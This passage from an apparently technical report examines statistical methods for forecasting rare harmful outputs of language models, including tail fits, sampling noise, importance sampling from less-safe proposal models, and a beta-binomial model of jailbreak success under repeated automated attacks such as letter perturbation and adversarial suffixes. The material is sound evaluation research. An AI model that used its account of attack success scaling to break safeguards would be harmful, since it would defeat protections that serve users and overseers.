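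These results come from a range in which sampling works fairly well. If the average rise of 0.29 and the average threefold increase describe the same typical case, the highest estimate went from about 0.15 in the evaluation set to about 0.44 in deployment (own calculation). An estimate of 0.15 is 15 successes in 100 responses. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about behaviors that even the riskiest evaluation query elicits only once in 1,000 responses.

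The "actual" values were also estimates from 100 or 500 responses. Near 0.44, the standard error with 100 responses is 0.05, which hardly affects the comparison. At small probabilities, sampling error can hide most of a forecast's error, as a worked example below shows.

### How noise enters the ten highest scores

Suppose a query has a true elicitation probability p and the forecaster samples k independent responses. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the sampling noise affects the tail fit in five steps.

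1. The estimate has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(kp)). For small p this is about 1/√(kp), so what matters is the expected number of successes, kp.
2. The smallest estimate above zero is 1/k. With 100 responses, no query can have an estimate between 0 and 0.01.
3. With probability (1 − p)^k, a query has no success and therefore no finite ψ.
4. Estimates can only be multiples of 1/k, so many queries tie. The ten highest scores may consist of only two or three different values.
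5. The forecaster picks the ten highest estimates, which favors queries that happened to have more successes than expected. An estimate that is unbiased for a query chosen in advance is too high on average for a query chosen because its estimate was high.

The table shows the first and third steps for 100 responses per query, and how many responses would reduce the relative error to 10% (own calculation).

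| True p | Relative standard error | Chance of no success | Responses needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | below 0.001% | 100 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.003% | 900 |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 316% | 90% | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 1,000% | 99% | about 1 million |

As an extreme case, suppose that all 1,000 queries in an evaluation set have an elicitation probability of exactly 0.001, and that the forecaster samples 100 responses to each. Because no query is riskier than any other, the correct forecast of the worst-query risk is 0.001 for a deployment of any size.

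On average, about 905 queries will have no success, about 90 will have one and about five will have two or more. The ten highest estimates are typically five of 0.02 and five of 0.01, which are 10 to 20 times too high. The Gumbel-tail line through these ten points has a slope of −6.8. It forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.09 for 10,000 queries, 0.18 for 100,000 and 0.29 for a million (own calculation). The last forecast is nearly 300 times too high, and the forecaster could not detect the error from the ten points alone.

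Checking the forecast against sampled values would reveal only part of the error. In a deployment set of 10,000 such queries with 100 responses each, the probability that at least one query has three or more successes is about 78%, so the sampled worst-query risk, taken as the actual value, would usually be 0.03. The forecast of 0.09 would then appear too high by a factor of three, although it is about 90 times the true value (own calculation).

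Sampling more responses per query reduces the overestimate slowly. With 1,000 responses per query, the ten highest estimates would be about 0.004 to 0.005. With 10,000 per query, or ten million in total, they would still be about twice the true value (own calculation).

The distortion is much smaller when each query in the fit has several expected successes. For elicitation probabilities between 1% and 50%, 100 responses give ψ a standard error σ of roughly 0.12 to 0.22. If this noise is normal and equally large for all queries, and the true tail is a straight line with slope −α that continues well below the ten highest scores, the noise leaves the slope unchanged and multiplies the survival function by exp(α²σ²/2). For α = 5, the threshold frequency is then 20 to 80% too high (own calculation). The approximation is crude near 1%, where binomial noise is far from normal. Still, an error below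 a factor of two is small compared with the other errors in these forecasts, which probably explains why the Haiku experiment worked as well as it did.

### The occurrence rate from the same responses

The noise that distorts the tail fit largely cancels in the mean. In the example with 1,000 identical queries, the forecaster expects 100 successes among 100,000 responses, so the mean of the 1,000 estimates is 0.001 on average, with a standard error of 0.0001. The same responses therefore estimate the occurrence rate to within about 10%, even though they give a worst-query forecast nearly 300 times too high (own calculation). Estimates of zero cause no difficulty because the mean does not use a logarithm.

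If the queries differ in risk, the variance of the mean is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk),

where Var(p) and E refer to the variation across queries. For a fixed total of mk responses, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as m grows. Someone who wants only the occurrence rate should therefore take one response to each of 100,000 different queries rather than 100 responses to each of 1,000. A tail fit needs the opposite, many responses per query, so one budget can't serve both purposes equally well.

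An unbiased mean can still be far off in a single test. If one query in 10,000 always elicits the behavior and the others never do, the occurrence rate is 0.0001. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries will include none that elicit the behavior about 90% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate will be at least 0.001, ten times the true rate (own calculation). Sampling more responses per query would not help, because the missing information is about queries that the developer never tested.

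### Tail fits to data with measurement error

Economists and earth scientists also fit tails to values they can measure only with noise. Morozov (2022), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, studies cases where a researcher estimates a value for each of many units, such as the productivity of each firm, from a limited number of observations. He notes that noise averages out in a mean but not in an extreme quantile, and derives conditions under which the largest noisy estimates behave like the largest true values. These conditions can be mild for unbounded distributions. For example, if the noise has more than eight finite moments, the number of units only has to grow more slowly than the fourth power of the number of observations per unit. The conditions may be stricter for distributions with an upper limit.

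The fourth-power condition applies as the samples grow while the distribution of true values stays fixed. It gives no guarantee when most true probabilities are far below 1/k, even if 1,000 queries with 100 responses each seem to meet it easily because 100⁴ is 100 million. The elicitation score also violates the moment assumption, because its noise is infinite if an estimated probability can be zero.

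*Moment Estimator-Based Extreme Quantile Estimation with Erroneous Observations* (2025) reports that estimates of extreme quantiles are especially sensitive to measurement errors when the tail index is zero or negative. In these cases, the error in the quantile estimate may not disappear unless the measurement errors shrink quickly enough. The Gumbel-tail method assumes an index of exactly zero, so this is another reason to use it with caution.

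*Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies how noise distorts the fitted tail of earthquake magnitudes. Far more values lie just below a high threshold than just above it, so symmetric noise pushes more values up across the threshold than down. The sample of apparent extremes therefore becomes too large and includes ordinary values.

They simulated 200 datasets of 2,000 values each. The tail had a scale of 0.6 (a larger scale means the tail falls more slowly), and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. As the noise grew, the fit that ignored it overestimated the scale and underestimated the tail index by more. In the Gumbel-tail method, an overestimated scale would make the line too flat and the forecasts too high.

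Sampled elicitation scores are noisy by this standard. A line with slope −5 corresponds to a scale of 0.2, about the same as the standard error of ψ with 100 responses (own calculation). In the largest-noise simulation by Yue and colleagues, the noise was two thirds of the scale. The factor of less than two calculated above therefore depends on the true line continuing well below the fitted scores. If the bulk of the distribution has another shape, noise carries that shape into the tail.

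The correction models the whole distribution of true values, with a flexible curve for the bulk and an extreme-value tail above it. It then calculates the distribution of noisy values this model would produce and adjusts the parameters to match the data. At the highest noise level, the correction removed about half of the error that noise added to the scale, but only about a quarter of the error it added to the tail index. At the lowest noise level, the correction had no clear benefit because estimating the noise added uncertainty.

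Unlike the noise in earthquake magnitudes, the noise in sampled elicitation probabilities depends on the true value and is very skewed near zero, so a correction for normal noise doesn't apply. A query with k successes in k responses is also a problem, because its estimated probability is 1 and its ψ is plus infinity. *Estimating long memory in panel random-coefficient AR(1) data* (2017) deals with a related problem, the tail of a quantity between 0 and 1 near its upper limit, by truncating the noisy estimates there.

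### Fresh samples and adaptive sampling

The simplest way to correct for selecting lucky queries is to sample again. The forecaster uses a first round of responses only to choose queries, then estimates their elicitation probabilities from new responses, so the estimates are unbiased. In the example with identical queries, 100 new responses to each of the top ten would contain about one success in total instead of the earlier fifteen, and the apparent tail would disappear. To measure probabilities near 0.001 with a relative error of about 30%, the forecaster would need 10,000 new responses per query. For ten queries, that is as many responses as in the whole first round.

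This remedy assumes that the first round found the riskiest queries. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 queries have an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the other 990 have 0.001. After 100 responses each, only about three of the ten riskier queries will be among the ten highest estimates. If the forecaster resamples every query with at least one success, roughly 100 queries, the resampled group will include about six of the ten (own calculation). Fresh samples correct the estimates that were too high but can't recover the riskier queries that had no successes in the first round, so the new line may be too low. If the forecaster then ranks the resampled queries by their new estimates, a weaker form of the selection problem returns.

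Adaptive sampling spreads this process over many small rounds. Jones and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could stop sampling from queries that are unlikely to end up among the highest, and they also propose importance sampling. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses dynamic sampling to divide a fixed budget unequally among problems, for the related task of predicting how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts.

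A stopping rule that depends on the results can bias the estimate. Suppose a forecaster samples each query until the first success and then uses one divided by the number of responses as the estimate. For p = 0.001, this estimate is 0.0069 on average, almost seven times too high (own calculation), because an early success stops the sampling before failures can offset it. Drawing fresh responses for the final estimate avoids this bias. Fitting a statistical model to the success counts also avoids it, because the likelihood of a sequence of successes and failures depends on p in the same way whatever rule ended the sampling.

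### A beta-binomial model of the counts

Instead of estimating p for each query and then fitting a distribution to the estimates, a forecaster can fit the distribution directly to the counts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did this for jailbreaks, attempts to make a model give a harmful response it would normally refuse. They assume that p varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, here called s and t. The probability of H successes in k attempts is then

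P(H) = (k choose H) × B(H + s, k − H + t)/B(s, t),

where B is the beta function. The forecaster chooses the s and t that make the observed counts most probable.

The formula accounts for sampling noise, so it can treat a request with no successes like any other observation. Such a result is consistent with p = 0, with p = 0.001 and, to a lesser degree, with p = 0.01. Feng and colleagues reject the alternative of computing H/k for each request and fitting the beta distribution to these ratios as if they were exact. That likelihood contains log(H/k), so it fails when H = 0, as ψ does. Their model also allows the number of attempts to vary between requests, so it suits adaptive sampling.

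Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They used three automated attacks, each of which generated a new adversarial version of the request for every attempt, so p here describes a request rather than one fixed text. One attack randomly changes letters and capitalization, another adds a suffix written by a trained model, and the third rewrites the request according to a strategy. They ran each attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini and scored the responses with two different judges. For each of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values.

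From a random 100 of these attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that an attacker would break within 1,000 attempts. Under the beta distribution, the share still unbroken after N attempts falls approximately as N^(−s). Their preferred forecast therefore starts from the observed share A that the attack broke within k attempts:

share broken within N attempts = 1 − (1 − A)(k/N)^s.

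For example, the fitted s was 0.37 for the letter-changing attack on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges. If the attack succeeds on 75% of requests within 100 attempts, the formula gives 89% within 1,000 attempts (own calculation: 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.37).

The forecasts were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average across the twelve combinations, compared with 12.04 points for a baseline that inserted H/k directly into 1 − (1 − p)^N. The baseline assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, but a request with p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling noise therefore leads the baseline to underestimate the risk from persistent attackers, even though the same noise exaggerates the risk of the riskiest query. The corrected forecasts were also slightly too low in nine of the twelve combinations.

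For a fixed total number of attempts, many noisy counts can be more useful than a few precise ones, provided that the assumed distribution is right. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and true values of s = 0.4 and t = 4, Feng and colleagues estimated s most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests, and t with about five attempts on each of 2,000. In the experiment, 50 attempts on each of 159 requests gave an average error of 2.15 points, and 200 attempts on each of 40 requests gave 2.27.

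The beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three were borderline or had unusually many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. For requests that an attack can never break, Feng and colleagues propose an extra group with p exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied their model to other attacks and needed such a group, because a single beta distribution could not describe both the large share of requests that never broke in 100 attempts and the ones that broke almost every time. But 100 failed attempts don't show that a request is unbreakable, since a request with p = 0.001 would produce the same result 90% of the time. The estimated size of the group therefore depends heavily on the distribution assumed for the other requests.

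A more serious limitation for tail forecasts is that the experiment tested the low end of the distribution of p. The growth of the broken share from 100 to 1,000 attempts depends on requests with small p, which the parameter s describes, whereas the worst-query risk depends on requests with large p. Near p = 1, a beta distribution has a survival function proportional to (1 − p)^t. Since −log p is close to 1 − p there, this is a Gumbel-tail line with slope −t (own calculation). The beta-binomial model can therefore produce the same kind of forecast as the Gumbel-tail method, but it estimates the slope from all queries instead of the top ten. This makes it less sensitive to lucky queries, and it also means the model extrapolates from typical queries, which is the weakness of the log-normal baseline.

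In the example with 1,000 identical queries, each with p = 0.001, about 4.6 queries should have two or more successes in 100 responses. If p instead follows a beta distribution with the same mean and s = 1, so that it varies substantially between queries, the expected number is 8.2. Such counts vary by two or three by chance, so one evaluation set is often not enough to distinguish the two cases. The worst-query risk for a million queries is 0.001 in the first case and 0.014 in the second (own calculation). The forecaster is therefore still uncertain by a factor of 14 after the correction, but both values are far below the 0.29 that the uncorrected line gives.

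The correction works because the forecaster knows how the noise arises, with independent responses producing binomial counts. *Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) considers near-collisions in traffic, where researchers lack this knowledge because the measurement error follows no simple additive rule and they cannot calibrate it independently. Under the paper's assumptions, the data determine the shape of the tail but not the rate of dangerous events. In one example, two combinations of true risk and measurement error produce the same data, although the rate is 78% higher in one than in the other. Repeated sampling has a similar problem when the judge's error rate is unknown. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the extra successes found by sampling many responses are incoherent text that the judge wrongly accepts.

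## Importance-sampled estimates of harmful responses

Importance sampling is meant to reduce the noise of plain repeated sampling by drawing responses from an altered model that shows the behavior more often. Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) used it to estimate how likely individual queries are to get a harmful response. They suggest using these estimates instead of Jones and colleagues' string probabilities because the estimates cover every wording of the harmful content.

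### The estimator and its variance

The altered model is called the proposal. For a fixed query, let π(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, and g(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge model marks the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. With k responses from the proposal, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ), where w(x) = π(x)/g(x).

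If the proposal produces a particular harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original model does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can.

How far a single estimate strays from p depends on the proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

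Var(p̂) = (p²/k) × [(1 − u)/u + D/u].

Here u is the probability that a response from the proposal is harmful, and D is the variance of the harmful responses' weights divided by the square of their mean, which measures how unequal those weights are. Plain sampling is the special case u = p and D = 0. With p = 0.0001 and 500 responses, plain sampling has a relative standard error of 447%. A proposal with u = 0.2 and equal weights would reduce this to 9%, but with D = 20 the error would be 46% (own calculation).

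Angell and colleagues start from a version of the model that refuses less often. They bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token and by switching back to the original model after the first part of the response. A stronger alteration raises u but usually also raises D, because the altered model's harmful responses become less like those of the original. The researchers therefore use a tenth of the queries to search for settings that balance the two. They apply the same proposal to all queries, although it may suit some much better than others.

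### Harm scores and the saving in samples

Angell and colleagues used the 313 harmful requests from their test of repeated sampling, which come from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A small judge model trained for this benchmark scored each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. They drew up to 1,000 responses per query from the proposal and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 plain responses. The estimates generally agreed for all five models, and the researchers estimated that importance sampling was 10 to 20 times more efficient. They also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading queries for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

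The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities below one in 1,000. Angell and colleagues write that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of one in 10,000, but at that level the 10,000 plain responses contain one harmful response on average. They excluded queries with no harmful responses among these 10,000. A query with p = 0.00001 would pass this filter only 10% of the time, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high (own calculation), so a correct estimate would look like an underestimate. The researchers raised all estimates to at least one in a million, since zero has no logarithm. If they also used this floor to calculate their average error on a logarithmic scale, it partly determines how poorly plain sampling scores. When the reference is 0.0001, an estimate of zero would count as an error of two orders of magnitude, and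 a lower floor would make the error larger.

An outside test of the method was much less favorable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses as a baseline for their own method. The table shows their averages over five runs for three categories of StrongREJECT requests. The effective sample size is (Σwh)²/Σ(wh)², roughly the number of equally weighted harmful responses that would be as informative as those in the sample. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the relative standard error of a single run of plain sampling with the same number of responses.

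| Category | Rate in 10,000 plain responses | Harmful share of the proposal's responses | Effective sample size | Error of the average estimate | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 5.9 | 31% too low | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 44% too low | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 129% too high | 62% |

In two of the three categories, the proposal produced harmful responses less often than the original model, although it is meant to produce them more often. This suggests that the rerun's search for good settings went wrong, perhaps because the budget was small, and not that the method can't work. But a forecaster who applies the method to a new model could run into the same problem. Harmful responses were also common enough for plain sampling to do well, so the test doesn't cover the lower rates where importance sampling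 should help most.

### The forecast for paraphrased requests

To study how wording affects risk, Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 313 requests. It refused four, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Plain sampling supports the high estimates. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses sampled per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates.

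An estimate like 5 × 10⁻¹² is too small to feasibly confirm by sampling directly from the original model. It means the original model would almost never produce the harmful responses sampled from the proposal. The original model may have other, more likely ways of giving a harmful answer that did not appear in those samples.

To test a forecast, the researchers then randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases (about 2,300 queries) to an evaluation set and 70% (about 5,400) to a deployment set. They took the fraction f of evaluation queries with an estimated probability above τ and used their relation 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ. They report that the forecasts came close to the values in the deployment set at several thresholds.

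The forecast uses the measured distribution without fitting a tail, so the forecast probability is zero for any threshold above the highest evaluation estimate, however large n becomes. For a threshold just below that estimate, the probability is about 90% for 5,400 queries (own calculation). The method can therefore describe a deployment set similar in size to the evaluation set, but it can't forecast risks higher than any in the evaluation set, which is what the Gumbel-tail method is for.

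The random split also made the task easier. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request land in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500 (own calculation), so almost certainly every request appeared in the evaluation set. The test therefore shows that the forecast carries over to new wordings of known requests. Testing it on new requests would have required keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same set. Both sets also used the same kind of estimate, so if the proposal systematically misses some harmful responses, the forecast and the value it is compared with are both too low and can still agree.

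### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri take another approach in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response). They also use a less safe variant of the model, but instead of reweighting its responses they extrapolate from it:

1. Build a series of intermediate models by averaging the logits of the two models at every token. A weight t runs from 0 for the less safe variant to 1 for the original.
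2. Starting near the original, move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses at each step, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
3. Move back towards the original, sampling 13 to 100 responses per step, and stop at the first step where none complies.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to t = 1.

The linear fit is based on Pernice and Aranguri's observation that the logarithm of the rate is roughly linear in t as long as the rate is below 50%. They caution that this may not hold elsewhere. If the relation is not linear near the original model, the forecast will have an error that sampling more responses would not remove.

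The stopping rule adds another error. If the true rate at some step is 0.5%, a sample of 100 responses has a 39% chance of including at least one compliant response (own calculation). The step enters the fit only if the sample includes one, so its estimated rate is at least 1%. The lowest points in the fit therefore tend to be too high, which flattens the line and raises the forecast.

The figure of 30 comes from a sorting task. The researchers took HarmBench prompts that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 responses, and measured how well each method separated those with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those with none. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random prompt from the first group scores higher than a random prompt from the second. Their method reached the same AUROC as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also outperformed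 importance sampling.

This doesn't show that the estimated rates are right, because multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin a tail forecast. Pernice and Aranguri plot estimated and measured rates for some individual prompts, but they report no average error. Their importance sampling also used the less safe variant as the proposal, without the mixing, switching and tuning of Angell and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that the new method beats the tuned version. The comparison slightly favored plain sampling, though, because the researchers simulated it from the same 100,000 responses that defined the groups. Plain sampling could therefore never give a score above zero to a prompt in the group without compliant responses.

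So far the evidence covers one small model, one kind of behavior and at most 200 prompts. Pernice and Aranguri expect the method to work for any pass-or-fail test, including whole red-teaming pipelines, but they have not tried this.

### Why an unbiased estimate can mislead a tail fit

An importance-sampled estimate can be correct on average even when almost every individual estimate is wrong. Yang and colleagues trace this to under-coverage, where the proposal rarely generates harmful responses that make up much of the original model's risk. A response's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the models compound over a long response, and a few responses can receive enormous weights.

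Suppose a query has probability p of producing a harmful response, and 90% of that probability lies in a region of responses that the proposal reaches once in 1,000 draws. The proposal covers the other 10% well. If the forecaster draws 100 responses, each one from the rare region has to add 9p to the estimate on average for the estimate to be unbiased (own calculation).

| Responses from the rare region | Probability | Estimate |
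|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0.1p |
| One | 9.1% | 9.1p |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 18.1p or more |

The estimates average exactly p, but no run gives an estimate close to p. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates are 0.8 orders of magnitude too low.

A tail fit has the opposite error because it uses the highest estimates, which can be far too high. If 1,000 queries all have p = 0.001, as in the example for plain sampling, about 905 of them receive an estimate of 0.0001. The ten highest estimates are typically five of about 0.018 and five of about 0.009. The Gumbel-tail line through these ten forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.27 for a million queries, when the correct value is 0.001. Importance sampling has hardly helped, since plain sampling with 100 responses gave 0.29. If all queries have p = 0.000001 instead, the forecast for a million queries is about 0.0008, more than 800 times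 too high (own calculation).

The distortion is harder to notice when queries differ in risk. If the true tail is a line with slope −5 and every query has the same kind of rare region, the estimated share of queries with risk above 1% is 0.7 times the true share. The ratio rises to 1.6 for risk above 5% and 2.9 for risk above 10% (own calculation). A forecaster who checked only the share above 1% would find it nearly right, although 96% of the queries counted in it are overestimated. The fitted line is too flat, and the error grows as the forecast extends further. Estimates for risky queries can exceed 1, which leaves ψ undefined.

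The variance doesn't show how a typical run behaves either. If half of the proposal's responses are harmful, the first term in the brackets of the variance formula is about 1, and the second, which accounts for the unequal weights, is about 808. For p = 0.000001, the corresponding total for plain sampling would be a million. Importance sampling therefore needs about 1,200 times fewer responses for the same variance, but in nine runs out of ten its estimate is a tenth of the true value (own calculation).

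The mean over many queries is affected much less. In the example with 1,000 identical queries, the average of all the estimates has a relative standard error of about 9% (own calculation). Importance sampling can therefore give a good estimate of the occurrence rate from the same responses that produce a bad tail fit.

Sampling more responses eventually solves the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number needed is roughly e raised to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of interest (here, the original model's harmful responses) differs from the proposal. The formula gives about 390 responses for the example, but this is only a rough threshold, since 390 responses still miss the rare region 68% of the time and it takes 3,000 to reduce this to 5% (own calculation). *Beyond exponential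 tilting* (2026) notes that the divergence can be finite even when the variance is infinite, because it averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones. In practice, the forecaster can't calculate the divergence or the variance, because both depend on harmful responses that may not be in the sample.

### Effective sample size, repeated runs and plain sampling

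A low effective sample size is a useful warning of an overestimate. In the worked example, it is close to 1 whenever a single response from the rare region dominates the estimate. But when the sample misses the region, the remaining weights can be nearly equal, which makes the effective sample size high even though the estimate is ten times too low. A forecaster who discards all estimates with a low effective sample size is left with the underestimates. A variant in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it can miss the same underestimates because it also relies on the weights of the responses drawn.

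Liu and colleagues used the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate, from 14,336 responses per run, how often a small story-writing model continues a given opening with a toxic story. Over 40 runs, the standard deviation of the estimates was more than twice their average, although the effective sample size of 747 would imply a relative error of about 4%. Plain sampling with the same number of responses would have had a lower variance, though it would have returned zero about 84% of the time (own calculation).

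Repeating the whole estimate shows how much it varies, but agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the worked example, five runs of 100 responses all miss the rare region 61% of the time and then agree on a tenth of the true value (own calculation). Repeating the estimate with a second proposal, altered in a different way, is more informative because it may reach regions the first one misses.

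The number of runs also limits what a forecaster can learn about the largest errors. Yang and colleagues therefore report the error that 95% of estimates stay below, rather than the mean squared error, which depends heavily on extreme overestimates that a limited number of runs may not contain. Their own method trains the proposal to produce the event while penalizing departures from the original model. They tested it on events with verifiable probabilities, such as whether a particular word appears in the output. For 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the 95% error with 128 responses was 1.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 15. Even to get a nonzero estimate in 95% of runs, plain sampling would need about 30 million responses for the most frequent of these events and three billion for the rarest (own calculation). But with the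 trained proposal's accuracy, up to 50 of 1,000 query estimates could be off by more than a factor of 15, and a Gumbel-tail fit to those queries uses only the 10 highest estimates.

The strongest check is to compare the estimates with plain sampling, which needs the fewest responses for the queries that matter most to the fit. In the example with p = 0.001, the forecaster could draw 300 plain responses for each of the ten highest-ranked queries. If the importance-sampled estimates were right, about 41 of these 3,000 responses would be harmful, but the true expected number is three (own calculation). At p = 0.000001 the check needs far more responses, because measuring one such probability to within 30% takes about 11 million plain responses.

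A forecaster can also limit the overestimates in advance. If half of the responses come from the original model and the weights account for this mixture, no weight can exceed 2, so one response can add at most 2/k to the estimate. Mixing the two models equally at every token, as in Angell and colleagues' method, caps only each token's factor at 2, so after 20 tokens a weight can still reach about a million (own calculation). The cap on whole responses prevents false extremes but does not help find kinds of responses that both models rarely produce.

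These checks apply to only one definition of harm. Liu and colleagues tuned the method for stories above a high toxicity cutoff, then reused the responses for a lower one. The estimate was 3% too high for the original cutoff and 58% too low for the lower one, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. A developer who lowers the judge's cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5 would therefore need to choose a new proposal and draw new responses.

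## Logits as a score for a single output token

All the scores so far require the forecaster to estimate or assume how the score relates to the behavior. This is unnecessary when the behavior is the output of one particular token and the model uses greedy decoding. The risk score is then the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the link function steps from 0 to 1 where this gap is zero. The occurrence rate and the threshold frequency therefore both equal the fraction of queries with a positive gap. Any error in a forecast of that fraction must come from the estimated tail of the gap.

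### Rare tokens with known frequencies

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this setting in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight formally specified distributions of queries, from which a program can draw any number of queries. One consists of random hexadecimal characters. Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the program draws each token independently of the others.

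To find the true frequencies, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random queries per distribution. They chose 256 target tokens for each distribution, with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 passes through the model. With that many passes, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token with a frequency of one in ten million even once (own calculation).

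Two of their methods apply importance sampling to queries instead of responses. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each input token would raise the target's logit. It then samples tokens with higher estimates more often, choosing the token at each position independently. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on queries with a high target logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses, such as two matching tokens at the end of a query.

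Both methods require finding at least one query that produces the token, which can be impossible in practice. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives an example in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*: a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations (its internal numerical states) or logits and calculates how often the model would output the target token under that distribution.

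### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The more elaborate of their two extrapolation methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works with the activation vector from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on n random queries and record the activation vector for each.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated.
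3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and take its direction as d.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different queries. This gives n² synthetic activations.
6. Report the fraction of synthetic activations for which the target token has the highest logit.

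With 65,536 queries, the fifth step produces about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the queries used to compute the true frequencies. The smallest estimate above zero is therefore about 2 in ten billion (own calculation). The method avoids checking each combination by sorting the values of a and finding, for each b, which of them would give the token the highest logit.

Mixing parts from different queries is valid only if a and b are independent. Whitening guarantees only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target token wins only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in one query out of 10,000. Under independence, the token's frequency would be one in 100 million. If a tenth of the queries with an extreme a also had an extreme b, the true frequency would be a thousand times higher, at one in 100,000, and if the two extremes never occurred together,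 it would be zero. A sample of 65,536 queries would include only about six or seven with an extreme a, too few to tell these cases apart (own calculation).

### A normal curve fitted to the gap

The other extrapolation method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a simple baseline. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gap over the sampled queries, assumes that the gap follows a normal distribution and computes the probability that it exceeds zero. (In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula based on the normal density.)

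Suppose the gap has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, so zero lies five standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how an error in the standard deviation changes the estimate (own calculation).

| Standard deviation used | Distance to zero, in standard deviations | Estimated frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (10% too low) | 5.56 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 21 times too low |
| 2.0 (correct) | 5.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | none |
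| 2.2 (10% too high) | 4.55 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 times too high |

A small relative error in the standard deviation causes a relative error in the frequency that is larger by a factor of roughly the square of the distance, which is about 25 here.

Sampling noise alone would rarely cause such an error. With 65,536 queries, the estimated standard deviation of a normal distribution is accurate to about 0.3%, and an error of that size changes the estimated frequency by about 7%. The larger risk is that the gap isn't normally distributed. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. If the gap followed one with the same mean and standard deviation, the true frequency would be about 2,300 times the normal estimate (own calculation).

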